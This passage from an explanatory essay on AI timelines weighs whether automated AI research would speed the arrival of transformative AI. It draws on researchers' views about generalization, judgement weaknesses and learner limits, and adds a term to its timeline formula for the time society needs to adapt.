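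The index also can't provide much information about r, because it starts from a list of tasks that Anthropic staff did in July 2026. Someone looking for a new theory of learning might spend months reading and thinking without leaving many records, and might not work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of the year. Even if this is correct, automating every listed task would speed up the search for a missing idea only if those tasks, or something AI learns from them, lead to it.

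### Why fast research might still not transform society

Researchers who build models disagree about what could hold up automated research. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster asked three of them to imagine that superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036 and to name the most likely technical reason. All three work at companies that let them speak fairly openly.

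Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, described a world in which AI becomes extremely good at everything developers turn into a benchmark or training environment but never generalizes well beyond that, and continual learning remains unsolved. He called this unlikely because models already generalize to some extent from reinforcement learning. In the formula, P would be long in his scenario, but excellent results on well-specified tasks would hide this.

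John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, pointed to weaknesses in judgement and self-checking. He said a new model amazes people but seems less clever after about a month. Even if it writes far more code than a person, it does not make its user a hundred times as productive, because its weakest abilities still slow the work. These weaknesses limit s even if no paradigm is missing. Progress would speed up temporarily when developers fixed one weakness, then slow until they fixed the next.

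Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, asked how far transformers combined with reinforcement learning are from the best learner that could run on a chip. His question suggests why running millions of copies of an AI system slightly better than all humans at AI research might not overwhelm every other bottleneck, though many people assume it would. The copies might quickly improve the present recipe and approach its limit without discovering a much better learner. Progress could then plateau soon after a high s was measured.

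Society could also take a long time to change after the research succeeds. In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take automated AI research seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones.

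Because transformative AI means AI that has changed society, this argument adds a term to the formula:

T = W/s + P/r + D

D is the time that people and organisations need to adapt. Suppose that current methods are enough, so P is zero, but D is ten years. With W = 5, a tenfold speed-up of research cuts the total from 15 years to 10.5, as in the sceptics' original example. Automated research can save relatively little time even if the field needs no conceptual shift. However, D may overlap with much of the rest of the timeline, because adaptation can start before research ends and companies already reorganise their work around existing models.

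Byrnes would expect D to be short for the kind of AI he has in mind. He writes that economists usually assume people must do new research and development to fit AI into each job, while many LLM researchers expect other AIs to do it. He thinks a sufficiently good learner would not need this work, because it could take up an unfamiliar job as a person does. That would remove much of the technical work of adoption, but hospitals would still have to decide whether to trust the system, and legislatures would have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes.
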